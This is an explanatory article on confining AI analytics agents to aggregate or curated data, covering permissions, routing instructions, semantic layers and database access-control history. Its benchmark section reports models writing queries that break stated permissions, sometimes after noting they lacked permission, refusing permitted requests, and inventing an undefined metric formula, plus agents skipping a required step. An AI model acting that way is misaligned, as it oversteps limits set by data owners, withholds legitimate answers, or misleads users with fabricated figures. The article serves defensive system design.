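# Pre-aggregated data or raw logs: limiting what an AI analytics agent can reach

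## What an analytics agent reads: raw logs, aggregate tables and metadata

An analytics agent is a language model that answers plain-English questions about an organisation's data. It chooses which data to look at, writes a query, runs it on a database, reads the result and replies. Microsoft, Google, Snowflake and Databricks sell such agents with their data platforms, and OpenAI, Uber and Spotify have built their own for staff.

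One design principle for analytics agents is to keep them away from raw logs, which hold one row for every recorded event. The agent can read only aggregate tables, which hold counts and sums computed in advance, and metadata, meaning the names, descriptions and definitions that explain what the tables contain. Proponents argue that the agent should give fewer wrong answers because it has fewer and cleaner tables to choose from. They also argue that when it does err, or someone misuses it, it should do less harm because it never had the individual records. Either claim could be false even if the other is true, since a table can be easy to query correctly and still expose every customer's data.

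### A log and its daily summary

Imagine a company that runs an online writing assistant. Its servers add a row to a table called `requests` each time a user asks for something. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose users made only six requests in the week of Monday 23 November 2026.

| time | user_id | country | plan | request_text | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov, 09:14 | u17 | Canada | free | Shorten this cover letter | 0 |
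| 23 Nov, 09:16 | u17 | Canada | free | Make it less formal | 1 |
| 23 Nov, 13:40 | u42 | Canada | paid | Write to my landlord about the mould | 0 |
| 23 Nov, 20:05 | u58 | Iceland | paid | Explain my blood test results | 0 |
| 24 Nov, 08:31 | u17 | Canada | free | Translate this email into French | 0 |
| 24 Nov, 10:02 | u63 | Canada | paid | Summarise this contract | 1 |

Every night a short program in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, groups these rows by day and country, counts the requests and the different users, and adds up the errors. It stores the result as `daily_usage`:

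| day | country | requests | users | errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov | Canada | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 Nov | Iceland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 Nov | Canada | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two tables differ in grain, which is what one row stands for. Kimball Group (2008), a consultancy whose methods shaped much of how companies store data for analysis, gives the example of a supermarket sales table in which each row records one beep of the checkout scanner. A row in `requests` stands for one request, and a row in `daily_usage` stands for one country on one day. Country and day are dimensions, the attributes people use to group data. The counts of requests, users and errors are measures, the numbers people summarise.

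Aggregating data to a coarser grain removes dimensions. `daily_usage` can't show which plan the Canadian users were on, because the nightly program dropped that column along with the request text. Kimball Group treats this as a general property of aggregates, noting that sales by store, product and month are easy to derive from till records but lose most of those records' dimensions. The loss is a nuisance for an analyst, but it is much of the appeal for someone worried about what an agent might leak, because the table leaves out the request text that mentioned the mould and the blood test.

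But how much detail disappears depends on the grain. If the company adds plan to the daily table, so that each row stands for one country and one plan on one day, the six requests become five rows. The table is still an aggregate, but four of its five rows each describe a single request.

Organisations built aggregate tables long before they had language models, for speed, cost and agreed numbers. O'Reilly's *Invisible Aggregates* explains that a database has fewer rows to read when it answers from a summary. In one of Kimball Group's examples, a bank with 20 million accounts and ten years of history has 2.4 billion rows of monthly account records, not counting transactions. Storing the results also saves the company from paying for the same computation every time somebody refreshes a dashboard. Agreed numbers matter because internal tools can disagree. *The Journey Towards Metric Standardization*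 (Yu, Wu and Wang, 2021) describes two tools at Uber that showed 6.53 million and 6.20 million "shopping sessions" for the same city and period, because one of them used stale filters. Secrecy was hardly a reason for building these tables. Kimball Group defines aggregates as summaries that exist solely to make queries faster, and it considers it a fundamental mistake to publish only aggregates to users without letting them drill down to the detailed rows. Confining an agent to aggregates uses them for a new purpose, limiting access, and goes against Kimball Group's advice for human readers.

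### Bronze, silver and gold

Data usually passes through a middle stage between the raw log and the summary. Databricks' *What is the medallion lakehouse architecture?* calls the three stages bronze, silver and gold, and these names have spread well beyond the company's customers. Bronze is the raw data as it arrived. Databricks intends it for the programs that feed the next stage, not for analysts or data scientists, so keeping raw events away from most human readers is already normal practice. Silver is the same data after programs remove duplicates, correct types, deal with missing values and join related tables. Gold holds business-ready tables that match the questions people ask.

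In the writing assistant's case, `requests` is bronze and `daily_usage` is gold. A silver version of `requests` would leave out the company's own test accounts and use one spelling for each country, but it would still have one row per request, quite possibly with the text. Databricks says silver should always keep at least one non-aggregated version of each record.

An agent limited to gold tables may still see data about individual customers. Databricks describes gold data as "often highly aggregated", but the sample gold layer in its documentation includes a table in which each row gives one customer's average and total spending.

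The advice of dbt Labs, which makes a widely used tool for building such tables, goes further in this direction. Its *Marts* covers data marts, which are curated sets of tables for one business area. It recommends one table for each kind of thing the business cares about, such as an order, a customer, a payment or even a click, with one row for each instance. dbt Labs considers a table of users' orders per day to have moved "past marts into metrics". Its sample customer table holds each customer's first and last order dates and lifetime spending. An equivalent for the writing assistant would be a table called `accounts`, in which one row records that u58 lives in Iceland, pays, and made a single request on the evening of 23 November.

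Uber built Finch, its agent for financial questions, on a curated set of single-table data marts. Such a table is probably much easier to query correctly than raw logs, but the labels "mart" and "gold" don't specify a table's grain, meaning what one row represents. An agent's ability to find out about a person depends on that grain.

A semantic layer, which is also easy to confuse with an aggregate table, is a maintained set of definitions of metrics and dimensions from which software generates queries. For the writing assistant, it might define "active users" as the number of different accounts with at least one request, excluding test accounts, and let people break that number down by week, country or plan. Airbnb began work on Minerva, an early semantic layer, in 2017; in dbt Labs' *Robert Chang on Scaling Metrics @ Airbnb*, one of its builders sums up the aim as "define once use everywhere".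 An agent that works through Looker, Google's analytics product, does not have to invent a formula for active users, because it picks from fields that a developer has defined and then adds filters, sorting and limits, as Google Cloud explains.

But the semantic layer stores definitions, and totals are often calculated from detailed rows when a query runs. dbt Labs advises customers who use its semantic layer to keep their marts in smaller, less pre-combined tables, because this gives the layer more flexibility. So an agent may receive only well-defined totals while the underlying tables have one row per order or click. Whether it can also read those tables directly depends on its permissions. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, the documentation for a product that turns questions into SQL, lists read permission on the underlying tables as one of the user's requirements.

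### One question, step by step

On Monday 30 November a manager at the company asks: "How many people used the product in Canada last week?"

The agent first has to interpret the manager's question. The log records accounts, and one person may have two of them. "Used" could mean sending a request or getting an answer, which determines whether u63 counts, since its only request failed. "Last week" could mean Monday to Sunday or the past seven days. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, report that their agent asks the user when a question is unclear and uses a default if it gets no reply, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question without dates. Suppose the manager's agent decides to count accounts that sent at least one request from Monday to Sunday.

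The agent then has to find a source. OpenAI's agent had 70,000 datasets to choose from when Xu and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* puts the figure at 90,000 by May. Many of the tables look alike. One OpenAI employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ. Some include logged-out users and some do not, for example, which changes a count of people. Spotify's *Encoding Your Domain Expert* gives a similar number of datasets and adds that putting every table description into the model does not work at that scale. The agent therefore needs a search step. OpenAI's version gathers descriptions, past queries and notes drawn from the code that builds each table, and retrieves only the parts that seem relevant to the question. It also stores corrections from earlier conversations. In an example from Xu and colleagues,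 the agent had been working for more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users without this memory, and took 1 minute 22 seconds with it. This is a single example, not a systematic measurement, but it suggests that finding the right table is a large part of the work.

Next the agent writes a query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT user_id)
FROM requests
WHERE country = 'Canada'
  AND time >= '2026-11-23'
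  AND time < '2026-11-30';
```

The database, not the model, runs the query. Products usually add checks at this step. Microsoft's Fabric data agent, for instance, validates each query before it runs and allows only read-only queries.

The query returns a single number, 3, and the agent decides whether it looks plausible. If the log had stored Canada as "CA", the query would have returned 0, and a good agent would have investigated. Xu and colleagues say that when a wrong filter or a wrong join between tables gives their agent an empty result, it looks for the cause, changes the query and tries again. Ideally, the agent's report includes its assumptions, as in "three accounts in Canada sent at least one request between 23 and 29 November".

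Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, argue that human analysts bring context, judgment and scepticism to bad data and that autonomous agents bring none. "None" seems too strong, given how OpenAI's agent handles an empty result. Their concern still applies to errors that produce a believable number. For example, an agent that could read only `daily_usage` and added up the two Canadian rows would count u17 twice and report 4, which would not look odd.

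### When data reach the model

The language model often runs on another company's servers, and data from the database can reach it at two points in this sequence. In *The privacy trade-off no AI agent paper wants to discuss* (2026), Nelson, who works on an agent for investment data, distinguishes the information the model needs to write the query from the information it needs to put the result into words.

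A model could write the SQL above without receiving any rows, using only metadata (the table and column names, the column types and a sentence of description). But it might get the value "Canada" wrong, because a column name does not show how the database spells the values in that column. Snowflake calls wrong values a common failure of systems that turn questions into SQL, and gives the example of a user who asks about "USA" when the data has "United States of America". Its product therefore searches the stored values for a match. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* likewise lists sample values from selected columns among the things its agent uses. A list of countries reveals nothing sensitive, but sample values from `request_text` would expose the very data the company wanted to protect. Even names alone can be sensitive, and datasight's *What the AI sees* warns users about this, giving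 `patient_id` and `salary_usd` as examples.

Reading the result is different, because the model must receive the data it summarises. For the manager's question, it receives the number 3. If the manager then asks what people in Iceland wanted help with, the model receives a sentence about somebody's blood test. datasight, a tool for asking questions of a database, sends the model a small sample of the result, typically a few rows. It resends the whole conversation with every follow-up, so the model keeps receiving any sensitive row in it until the user starts a new chat. Microsoft limits its agent's chat responses to 25 rows and 25 columns. Such a cap keeps out large volumes of data, but the writing assistant's entire log for the week would fit within it four times.

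An analytics product can work without the model reading query results. Cortex Analyst writes the SQL, Snowflake's database runs it, and the user gets a table that the model has not read. This limits what the user can ask. A user who asks for a list of products and then for the revenue of "the second product" will not get an answer, because the model has no access to the earlier result. The product also does not attempt questions such as "What trends do you observe?", and the model cannot investigate an empty result because it never receives the results.

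Most newer agents do see the data. The agent mode in Databricks' product runs several queries, adjusts its plan after each result and then writes a report, so it has to see the results. The company's assurances have changed along with its products. An older version of Microsoft's *DatabricksIQ trust and safety* promised that Databricks "does not send row-level data" to the model, and an older page from Databricks said that its Assistant did not use query results. Databricks now lists sample values among the data it sends, and says that Genie Code, its coding agent, can analyse the output of code and read samples from tables.

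"The model sees no data" can mean several things. In the strict sense, neither rows nor results ever reach the model, as in a product that only returns tables. Nelson thinks the phrase more often means that the model sees no data while writing the query, which leaves open whether it reads the result. Some buyers may also take the phrase as a promise about storage, which depends on the contract. Nelson's own product sends result rows to an outside model under terms that forbid training on them and limit how long the provider keeps them.

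Even in the strict version, a model that has read only column names can still query `request_text`. The database will return it if the log is within the agent's reach, meaning the data its credentials allow it to read. Telling the agent to prefer `daily_usage` does not change that. If `daily_usage` is the only table within reach, a query can return at most three rows of counts for that week.

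## Permission, guidance and restricted queries: three ways to narrow an agent

Suppose the manager at the writing-assistant company then asks what people in Iceland wanted help with, and the agent writes a query for the `request_text` column of the raw log. Whether anyone can read about the blood test depends on how the company has narrowed the agent. The company may have limited the agent's reach by giving it credentials that can't access the log. It may only have routed the agent by telling it to use `daily_usage`. Or it may allow only restricted queries, which software assembles from predefined metrics. All three methods keep a well-behaved agent on curated data, but they differ in what happens when the model ignores them.

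### Limiting reach

An agent connects to a database with a credential, much as a person logs in with a username and password. An administrator decides which tables that credential can read. For the writing assistant, one line is enough:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON daily_usage TO analytics_agent;
```

The database checks this permission whenever a query arrives. If the administrator has not granted it to the agent on `requests`, the query for `request_text` fails, whether the model misread the question or followed a malicious instruction.

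*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a sensible query, but it uses an employee table that the analyst isn't allowed to read. The database rejects the query, which protects the data but leaves the analyst without an answer. The agent then has to find a permitted way to answer or explain why it can't. Some databases instead hide the forbidden values and return the rest without an error, which Fei and colleagues consider hard to debug. An agent that doesn't notice the gap could report an incomplete result as complete.

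### Routing

Routing uses instructions or search results to steer the agent toward some sources, but leaves the others open. Anthropic (2026) describes an elaborate version used by its own data team. The agent reads a "skill", a folder of text files, which requires it to try the company's semantic layer first for every data question. The agent may write its own SQL only if it finds no relevant metric in the layer or the layer can't produce a query. For those cases, the skill points it to a few dozen reference files so that it doesn't have to search a warehouse that can have millions of fields. The skill also includes rebuttals to the reasons agents give for skipping the semantic layer, such as "needs a join".

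Anthropic calls this requirement structural, but it is text given to the model. The list of excuses suggests that agents had been skipping the step. If the model doesn't follow the skill and its credentials allow access to a raw table, the query will still return rows. The skill's instructions call for a footer on every answer naming the kind of source, so a careful reader may notice afterwards that the model used raw data.

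Fei and colleagues measured how often models break written rules of this sort. They took three existing collections of database questions, invented job roles with permissions for particular columns, and put each role's permissions in the prompt. GPT-5 wrote a forbidden query in 2.6% of cases on the easiest collection, 10.5% on the next and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Skill at SQL did little to prevent violations. On the middle collection, a small model that Snowflake trained for SQL nearly matched GPT-5 when there were no permissions, but wrote forbidden queries in 65% of cases when there were. Sometimes a model correctly reasoned that the role lacked permission and then wrote the query anyway. Models also refused permitted requests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 8.6% of cases on the hardest collection.

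These are 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. But the violations occurred on ordinary benchmark questions, without anyone trying to trick the model, and they rose as the questions got harder. A prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow a company's restrictions.

Several vendors now say plainly that instructions do not enforce limits on an agent. *How to ground Genie Agents in both structured data and documents*, a Databricks article by Jung, argues that combining broad access with instructions makes the model the security perimeter, and that no auditor should accept this. Databricks sells the alternative, but the figures from Fei and colleagues support the argument. Lightdash, which makes analytics software, tells customers to treat agent instructions as "guidance rather than enforcement" and acknowledges an example in its own product. In one mode, the agent never receives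 query results and its instructions forbid it to state figures, but it can still write a number it has never seen in the data.

### Restricted queries

With restricted queries, the model doesn't write SQL for the database to run. It fills in something closer to an order form:

```yaml
metric: active_users
group_by: country
week_starting: 2026-11-23
```

The semantic layer turns this into SQL. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes a layer in which each entry pairs a description that the model reads with the exact database expression that the software uses. The model can therefore select "ordered revenue" without identifying the column that holds it. If its request includes `request_text` and no one has defined that field, the request fails because the software has no expression to look up.

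Mulcahy's *How we built a chat-with-data agent that doesn't AI generate SQL* describes a commercial version from a company called Inconvo. The model drafts a request that names a table, an operation and some filters. Ordinary code then checks that the table is open to queries and that the operation makes sense (only numeric columns can be summed, for example). The code also adds compulsory filters, such as the customer's own organisation number, and joins the model's filters to them with AND, so a user's prompt can narrow the result but never widen it. The software builds the SQL only after these steps. Mulcahy justifies this design by saying that checking arbitrary SQL to the same standard would be much harder. The account comes from the vendor, but the reasoning seems sound.

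The definitions determine how much such a system restricts the agent. If a developer at the writing assistant lists `user_id` among the dimensions, the agent can query "requests by user" and get one row per account.

The restriction also disappears if the agent has another way into the database. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) distinguishes a "runtime form" of semantic layer, in which software compiles the query, from a "context form", which is a document in the model's prompt. The context form amounts to routing. The system in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) is harder to classify. Its agent sends a request to the semantic layer and gets back compiled SQL with a preview of the results. But the layer can't express every query, so the agent typically reads the real column names from the compiled SQL and writes the final query itself. The layer guides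 that query but doesn't restrict it. Lightdash offers both arrangements. By default, its agents query through the semantic layer, which applies each user's row and column limits, but an optional SQL mode bypasses both the layer and those limits.

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tried a compromise in which the model writes SQL freely and code inspects it before it runs. The code checks for approved formulas, required filters and the limits on which rows the user may see, and it returns a failed query to the model with a list of faults for up to three revisions. No final query from any of the four models tested, including a fairly weak one, broke the row limits, but this result is less impressive because Pillai scored the queries with the same checks that had already screened them. The contrast with the rules left to the model's judgment is more informative. The model was supposed to refuse metrics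 that no one had defined, but when asked for a "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs.

The strictest option is to let the agent choose only among finished queries. In *Beyond the Query*, a Google Cloud article, Liotta and Caggioni (2026) describe this as the traditional way to serve data to outside customers, with a developer writing and testing each query and the user supplying only values such as a date. This approach is predictable, but a developer has to write a query for every new question. For agents that write their own SQL, Liotta and Caggioni conclude that the database has to enforce the boundaries.

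### The accuracy claim and the containment claim

The two arguments for keeping an agent away from raw logs apply to any limit on its scope. The accuracy argument is that a narrow scope makes wrong answers rarer, and the containment argument is that it limits the harm when something goes wrong.

Anthropic has a good explanation for why the accuracy claim might be true. Its agent's most common failure by far is that it doesn't find the correct table, column and definition for a concept, usually because several plausible candidates differ slightly. If "revenue" leads to one maintained dataset instead of forty candidates, much of the difficulty is gone before the agent writes any SQL.

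For this argument, the agent only has to avoid the other 39 datasets, so routing could be enough without locking them. The dataset it uses doesn't have to be an aggregate either, since a clean table with one row per order would also settle which revenue figure to use. Aggregates could even make the problem worse, because each additional table that seems to answer the question is another chance to pick the wrong one. For this reason, Anthropic advises deriving summary tables mechanically from the main datasets and not offering them alongside as alternatives.

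Refusals complicate the accuracy claim too. An agent that can read only `daily_usage` should decline to say what Icelanders wanted help with, which avoids a possible error but leaves the question unanswered. A low error rate therefore means little without the agent's coverage, which is the share of users' questions that can be answered correctly from the data it can read.

The containment claim assumes that the agent has already failed, so it can't rest on anything that depends on the model behaving as intended. This rules out routing but allows limited reach, and also restricted queries if the agent has no other access to the data. The claim is about how much harm an error can do, not how often errors happen. An agent confined to `daily_usage` might miscount users every day and still never reveal a request.

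The claims are hard to separate in real systems. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) points out that the products companies put between an agent and a warehouse combine at least three things: written definitions, search tools that come with a smaller set of tables, and calculations prepared in advance. When accuracy rises after a company installs one, the before-and-after figures don't show whether the smaller set of tables contributed.

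### Anthropic's Slack agent

*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) is the most detailed public account of an agent whose reach is deliberately limited. Peng and Zhao work on Anthropic's data team, and the agent is a version of the company's Claude model that employees can question in Slack.

The agent queries the warehouse through a service account, a credential that belongs to the software rather than to the person asking. This account can read the output tables of the semantic layer and the curated data marts that feed them. It can't read raw event streams, staging schemas that hold half-processed data, or the sandboxes where employees keep their own experiments.

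If a question needs data from outside this boundary, the agent reports this instead of guessing. Peng and Zhao add that this is also better for users, because nobody has validated the data outside. The warehouse keeps the agent out of the raw events whatever the model does, but reporting that a question is out of bounds depends on the model, which could instead answer from a curated table that almost fits. Peng and Zhao don't report how often that happens.

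Peng and Zhao warn that a curated table can still contain an email address, so they block personal data column by column. Claude flags any new column that seems to hold personal data, and a human decides on the label. The company's data catalogue records which columns feed which others, so the label follows the data into every table built from it. The service account has no clearance for labelled columns, so the warehouse lets it query only the rest of the table. For restricted data, the skill that Anthropic had published two months earlier told the model to give users the SQL to run themselves and not to return the results. The later arrangement doesn't depend on the model following that instruction.

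Everyone shares one account, so adding the agent to a channel gives the channel's members the agent's access. For this reason, only the data team adds it. Each query also has a label identifying the conversation and, where Slack provides it, the user. The labels let the team trace a query later, but they don't block anything.

Peng and Zhao advise other companies to set permissions before writing any agent code: "It's much easier to widen access later than to claw it back." They don't elaborate, but the claim is plausible. If a permission is too narrow, users complain and an administrator can widen it in minutes. Narrowing one is harder because people have built reports and habits that depend on the access, and removing it can't undo what they have already read.

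An agent can still choose how to query the data its permissions let it reach. Peng and Zhao track the share of their agent's queries that go through the governed layer rather than ad hoc SQL, and found this their most actionable metric. When the share fell, it was nearly always because an instruction file was out of date or people were asking something new. The agent's owners therefore both limit what it can reach and guide it toward the governed layer. Peng and Zhao report accuracy of about 95%, which they credit to the semantic layer, the skills and a set of test questions, not to the permissions.

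Besides querying the warehouse, the agent searches an index of company documents, discussions and incidents, for example to explain why sign-ups fell on a Tuesday. Table permissions don't limit its access to that material, and an incident report could easily name a customer.

Anthropic's agent is therefore clearly kept away from raw logs, but it does not seem to be confined to aggregates. The warning about email addresses implies that at least some of its marts have rows about individual people.

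### Uber's Finch

Uber described Finch in July 2025, a year before Anthropic's Slack write-up, and put more emphasis on accuracy. Finance staff had been searching several systems for the right figure or waiting hours or days for the data science team. Finch answers their questions in Slack from single-table data marts, so the model has no joins to get wrong. Uber adds that queries on simple tables run fast, so the model gets error messages quickly and can correct itself.

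Finch finds the right table by searching an index of column names, the values in those columns and the everyday terms staff use for both, so that "US&C" leads to the US and Canada region and "GBs" to gross bookings. When an employee asks for "the Q4 2024 GBs value", one part of the system identifies this as a request for data and passes it to the SQL Writer Agent, which looks up the terms, picks a table, reads any notes on that table's quirks and writes a query. The agent checks the employee's permissions before running the query. Uber says the index makes filters much more accurate than the usual method of showing a model the column names and a few sample rows, but gives no figures.

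Uber's Finch checks the permissions of the person asking, unlike Anthropic's agent, which uses a shared account. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent also lets people query only tables they are already allowed to read. Google's Looker does much the same with Explores, its prepared views of the data. *Chat with confidence* (Kuzma and Grinevskaja, 2025) notes that an administrator can limit conversation to some of the Explores a user can see. Uber lists Finch's check among the steps of the SQL Writer Agent. Containment depends on whether the database would also refuse a query if the agent skipped that step, which Uber doesn't explain.

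Uber called Finch good enough for the daily work of most finance teams but "not 100% reliable" and prone to hallucination. It planned a button that would let its chief executive and chief financial officer send an answer to a human expert for checking. So curated tables, a search index and permission checks still left errors that Uber didn't want its leaders to rely on, at least with the models of mid-2025.

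Uber also never states the grain of Finch's marts. They "consolidate frequently accessed financial and operational metrics", which suggests some summarising, but a single table could just as well have one row per trip. Uber's description is evidence for simple, well-labelled tables, although people sometimes cite systems like Finch in favour of aggregates.

### Hard cases

A curated table with one row per customer, like the writing assistant's `accounts`, passes every test except the one about grain. An agent that can read only `accounts` may well count customers more accurately than it would from the log, but it can still read individual customers' rows. Blocking the `user_id` column, as Anthropic might, would leave the rest of the Icelandic customer's row readable. The accuracy claim could therefore hold for this table even though the containment claim largely fails.

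`daily_usage` has the opposite problem. It is an aggregate table by any reasonable definition, but its row for Iceland on 23 November shows one request, one user and no errors. The nightly program computed that row exactly as it computed Canada's. An agent limited to this table can't reveal what the person asked, but it can reveal that someone in Iceland used the product that day. "Aggregate" describes how a company made a table and doesn't guarantee a minimum number of people in each row, so a company that wants at least ten has to add that rule itself.

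If an agent is told to use only aggregates but its credentials open the whole warehouse, this is routing, even if the agent has obeyed for a year. Its query history would look just like that of an agent with limited reach, so someone has to log in with the agent's credential and try to read `requests` to tell which kind it is.

Hiding a field in Lightdash doesn't stop an agent from reaching it. The setting removes the field from the menu that people see, but an agent can still query it by name. Lightdash also lets administrators list the schemas, or groups of tables, that an agent's SQL may read, and the software enforces this limit before it sends the query. But the list can't separate a curated table from a half-processed one in the same schema, and Lightdash calls limiting the warehouse credential "the stronger control".

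The last case is a query that runs over raw logs on demand but returns only totals. Semantic layers often work this way. Cube, which makes one, lets companies store common totals in advance and uses them when they fit the question. If none fits, it queries the original source. In rollup-only mode, Cube never queries the source, so it can't answer unless stored totals fit. Cube suggests this mode for companies that want to keep users' queries off the warehouse, since the warehouse can then stay switched off between updates. If an agent works through Cube, this setting also determines whether its answers can draw on raw rows.

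A database can also restrict queries to aggregated results. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* describes a rule that an owner can attach to a table so that queries return only groups of at least a minimum size. In its example, the minimum is three, and the table lists three mountains in New Hampshire, two in Vermont and one in Massachusetts. A query for average height by state returns 4,435 feet for New Hampshire and 3,543 feet for Vermont and Massachusetts combined, in a row with no state name.

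Suppose the same rule applies to the writing assistant's `requests` log, and the manager asks for requests and errors by plan. Unlike `daily_usage`, the log has a plan column, and the result is three requests and one error for each plan. But u17 sent all three free-plan requests, so the free-plan figures describe one person. The rule allows this because it counts rows rather than people. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* recommends naming a column that identifies the person or household and requiring a minimum number of people or households in each group. With `user_id` as that column, the three paying customers would still form a group, but u17 alone would not.

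This arrangement is a restricted query that the database enforces. It covers more questions than a stored table because it can answer ones that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the agent choose its filters and try again. Snowflake warns that a malicious user could work out a value from an individual row with enough queries, and recommends these policies for partners the owner already trusts.

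## Least privilege and database views: the access-control argument

Decades before language models, database owners had to decide who could see a total and who could see the rows behind it. Most of the reasoning for keeping an analytics agent away from raw logs comes from that earlier work on database access.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means that nobody has access until someone grants it.

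They give the example of an airline. A reservations clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger the clerk can name, while a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for the flight. Even though nobody suspects the reservations staff of anything, the airline may withhold the list from them so that a police request for it goes to a manager senior enough to decide.

The argument for least privilege applies even if nobody attacks the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They add that it makes improper uses of a permission less likely and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

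They write that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes but have "little value in providing protection". By that standard, telling an agent to prefer `daily_usage` is mistake prevention, and withholding permission on `requests` is protection.

Fail-safe defaults make mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, somebody can't do their work and complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden tables and forgets one, everything keeps working and the gap may stay open for years. Suppose the writing assistant's engineers copy the log to a table called `requests_backup` before a software upgrade. An agent that can read everything except `requests` can now read all the same text in the copy, while an agent with permission on `daily_usage` alone can't. Some databases let an administrator grant access to a whole schema, including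 tables created later, which again makes new tables readable by default.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judges that least privilege became a staple of security practice but complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access, failed to thrive. Access control for an AI agent needs both, because narrow permissions on the warehouse achieve little if the agent can find the same events in an unprotected exported spreadsheet.

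### Views as permissions

In the 1970s, file permissions usually applied to a whole file. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a file's owner might want to let others see only the average of its values. They thought this required a "protected subsystem", a set of programs with sole access to the data. Only a few advanced systems of the time supported one.

A database view is a stored query that people can use as if it were a table. Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger (1974), in *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System*, argued that a single mechanism could handle both views and permissions. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, developed the idea for System R, an experimental IBM database. In their example, a table lists employees' names, salaries, managers and departments, and a view holds only the average salary in each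 department. The owner can grant a colleague access to the view without the table. The colleague can read the averages but can't read individual salaries or run the query that defines the view. Griffiths and Wade call this "statistical" access.

The writing assistant's data team could do the same with its log:

```sql
CREATE VIEW usage_by_day AS
SELECT CAST(time AS DATE) AS day,
       COUNT(*)           AS requests,
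       SUM(error)         AS errors
FROM requests
GROUP BY CAST(time AS DATE);

GRANT SELECT ON usage_by_day TO analytics_agent;
```

When the agent queries the view, it gets four requests and one error for 23 November, and two requests and one error for 24 November. When it queries `requests`, it gets an error message.

This works because the database runs the view with the permissions of the person who defined it. Griffiths and Wade point out that the database can't translate a query on the view into a query on the table and run it as the user, since the user has no right to the table. When someone defines a view, the database also checks that they may read the underlying tables, so an employee without access to the log can't gain it by writing a view. But the database doesn't check whether a view is a summary. If an engineer adds `request_text` to the definition, the agent can read the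 text as well as the counts.

A view is what Griffiths and Wade call a dynamic window, not a copy like a stored aggregate table. If the team deletes a test account's rows from the log, `usage_by_day` changes at once, while `daily_usage` stays wrong until the nightly program rebuilds it. However, the database has to read the log again for each query to the view. Both options contain the agent equally well, because the agent cannot read the log itself in either case.

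Views also keep their limits when the underlying table changes. If an engineer adds an `email` column to `requests`, `usage_by_day` will not include it, because the view's definition lists only three columns. A grant on the entire `requests` table would cover the new column automatically.

System R let an owner attach a "grant option" to a permission, which allows the recipient to pass that permission on. If the owner later revoked the permission, the system also withdrew the permissions that depended on it and deleted any views left without the permissions they required. An analytics agent does not need the grant option, and the command above leaves it out.

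Griffiths and Wade explicitly assume that users are who they say they are, and they do not try to stop an authorised user from copying data to a place where others can read it. That second choice is a problem for an analytics agent, because an agent that posts a result in a Slack channel has made such a copy, and the database does not control who is in the channel. A permission limits what the agent reads but not where its answer goes, so a narrow view matters more for an agent than for one analyst working alone.

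### Rewriting the query

Separate views become awkward when every user has different rights. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described another approach, which they were building into INGRES, a database at Berkeley. Users write queries against the full tables, and the system adds conditions to each query before running it. Suppose Smith may see only his own record and asks for Jones's salary. The system adds the condition that the name must be Smith, so the query returns nothing because no row has both names.

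Query modification is simple and adds little to the running time, and it became popular. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) describes how Oracle's Virtual Private Database works in much the same way. An administrator writes a function that returns a condition, such as "the owner of the row is the current user", and the server appends that condition to each query on the table.

Stonebraker and Wong saw immediately that access restrictions can distort aggregates. In their sample table of six employees, Adams may see salaries only in the toy department but asks for the average salary in the company. If the system adds his restriction inside the average, it returns 12,500, the average for the two toy department employees, instead of the company average of 18,500. Stonebraker and Wong remark that the toy department's figure is "probably not what he wants".

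They considered allowing every average, or every average over enough rows, but a persistent user could then combine permitted results to work out one person's salary. So they let administrators choose between two rules. One adds the restriction to every total, and the other exempts unfiltered totals over the whole table.

Because of the exemption, two queries that mean the same thing can return different answers. Adams asks for the average salary and gets 18,500. He then asks for the average salary of everyone whose name comes after "AAAAA" in the alphabet, which is everyone, and gets 12,500. The exemption applies only to the first query because the second includes a condition. Stonebraker and Wong accepted this inconsistency in exchange for flexibility.

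This would be a bigger problem for an agent. Agents often add filters that seem harmless, such as a date range that happens to include all the data, and they tend to try several versions of a query when a result looks strange. An agent in Adams's position could see both numbers and spend a long time looking for a duplicate row or a bad join, when the real cause is a permission that doesn't appear in its SQL.

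### Silent filtering or rejection

In 2004 Rizvi, Mendelzon, Sudarshan and Roy named two ways of handling a query that goes beyond the user's access rights. In the Truman model, the system silently changes the query to cover only the data the user may see. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know his whole world is a television set. In the non-Truman model, the system either runs the query exactly as written or rejects it.

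Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues formalize the Truman model in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*. A user who runs a query *Q* on a database *D* expects *Q*(*D*), but the system returns *Q*(*D*ᵤ), where *D*ᵤ is the part of the database that the user may see. In their example, Alice, a student who may see only her own grades, asks for the highest grade in her databases course. The system returns her own highest grade in the course, and she may conclude that she is the best in the class.

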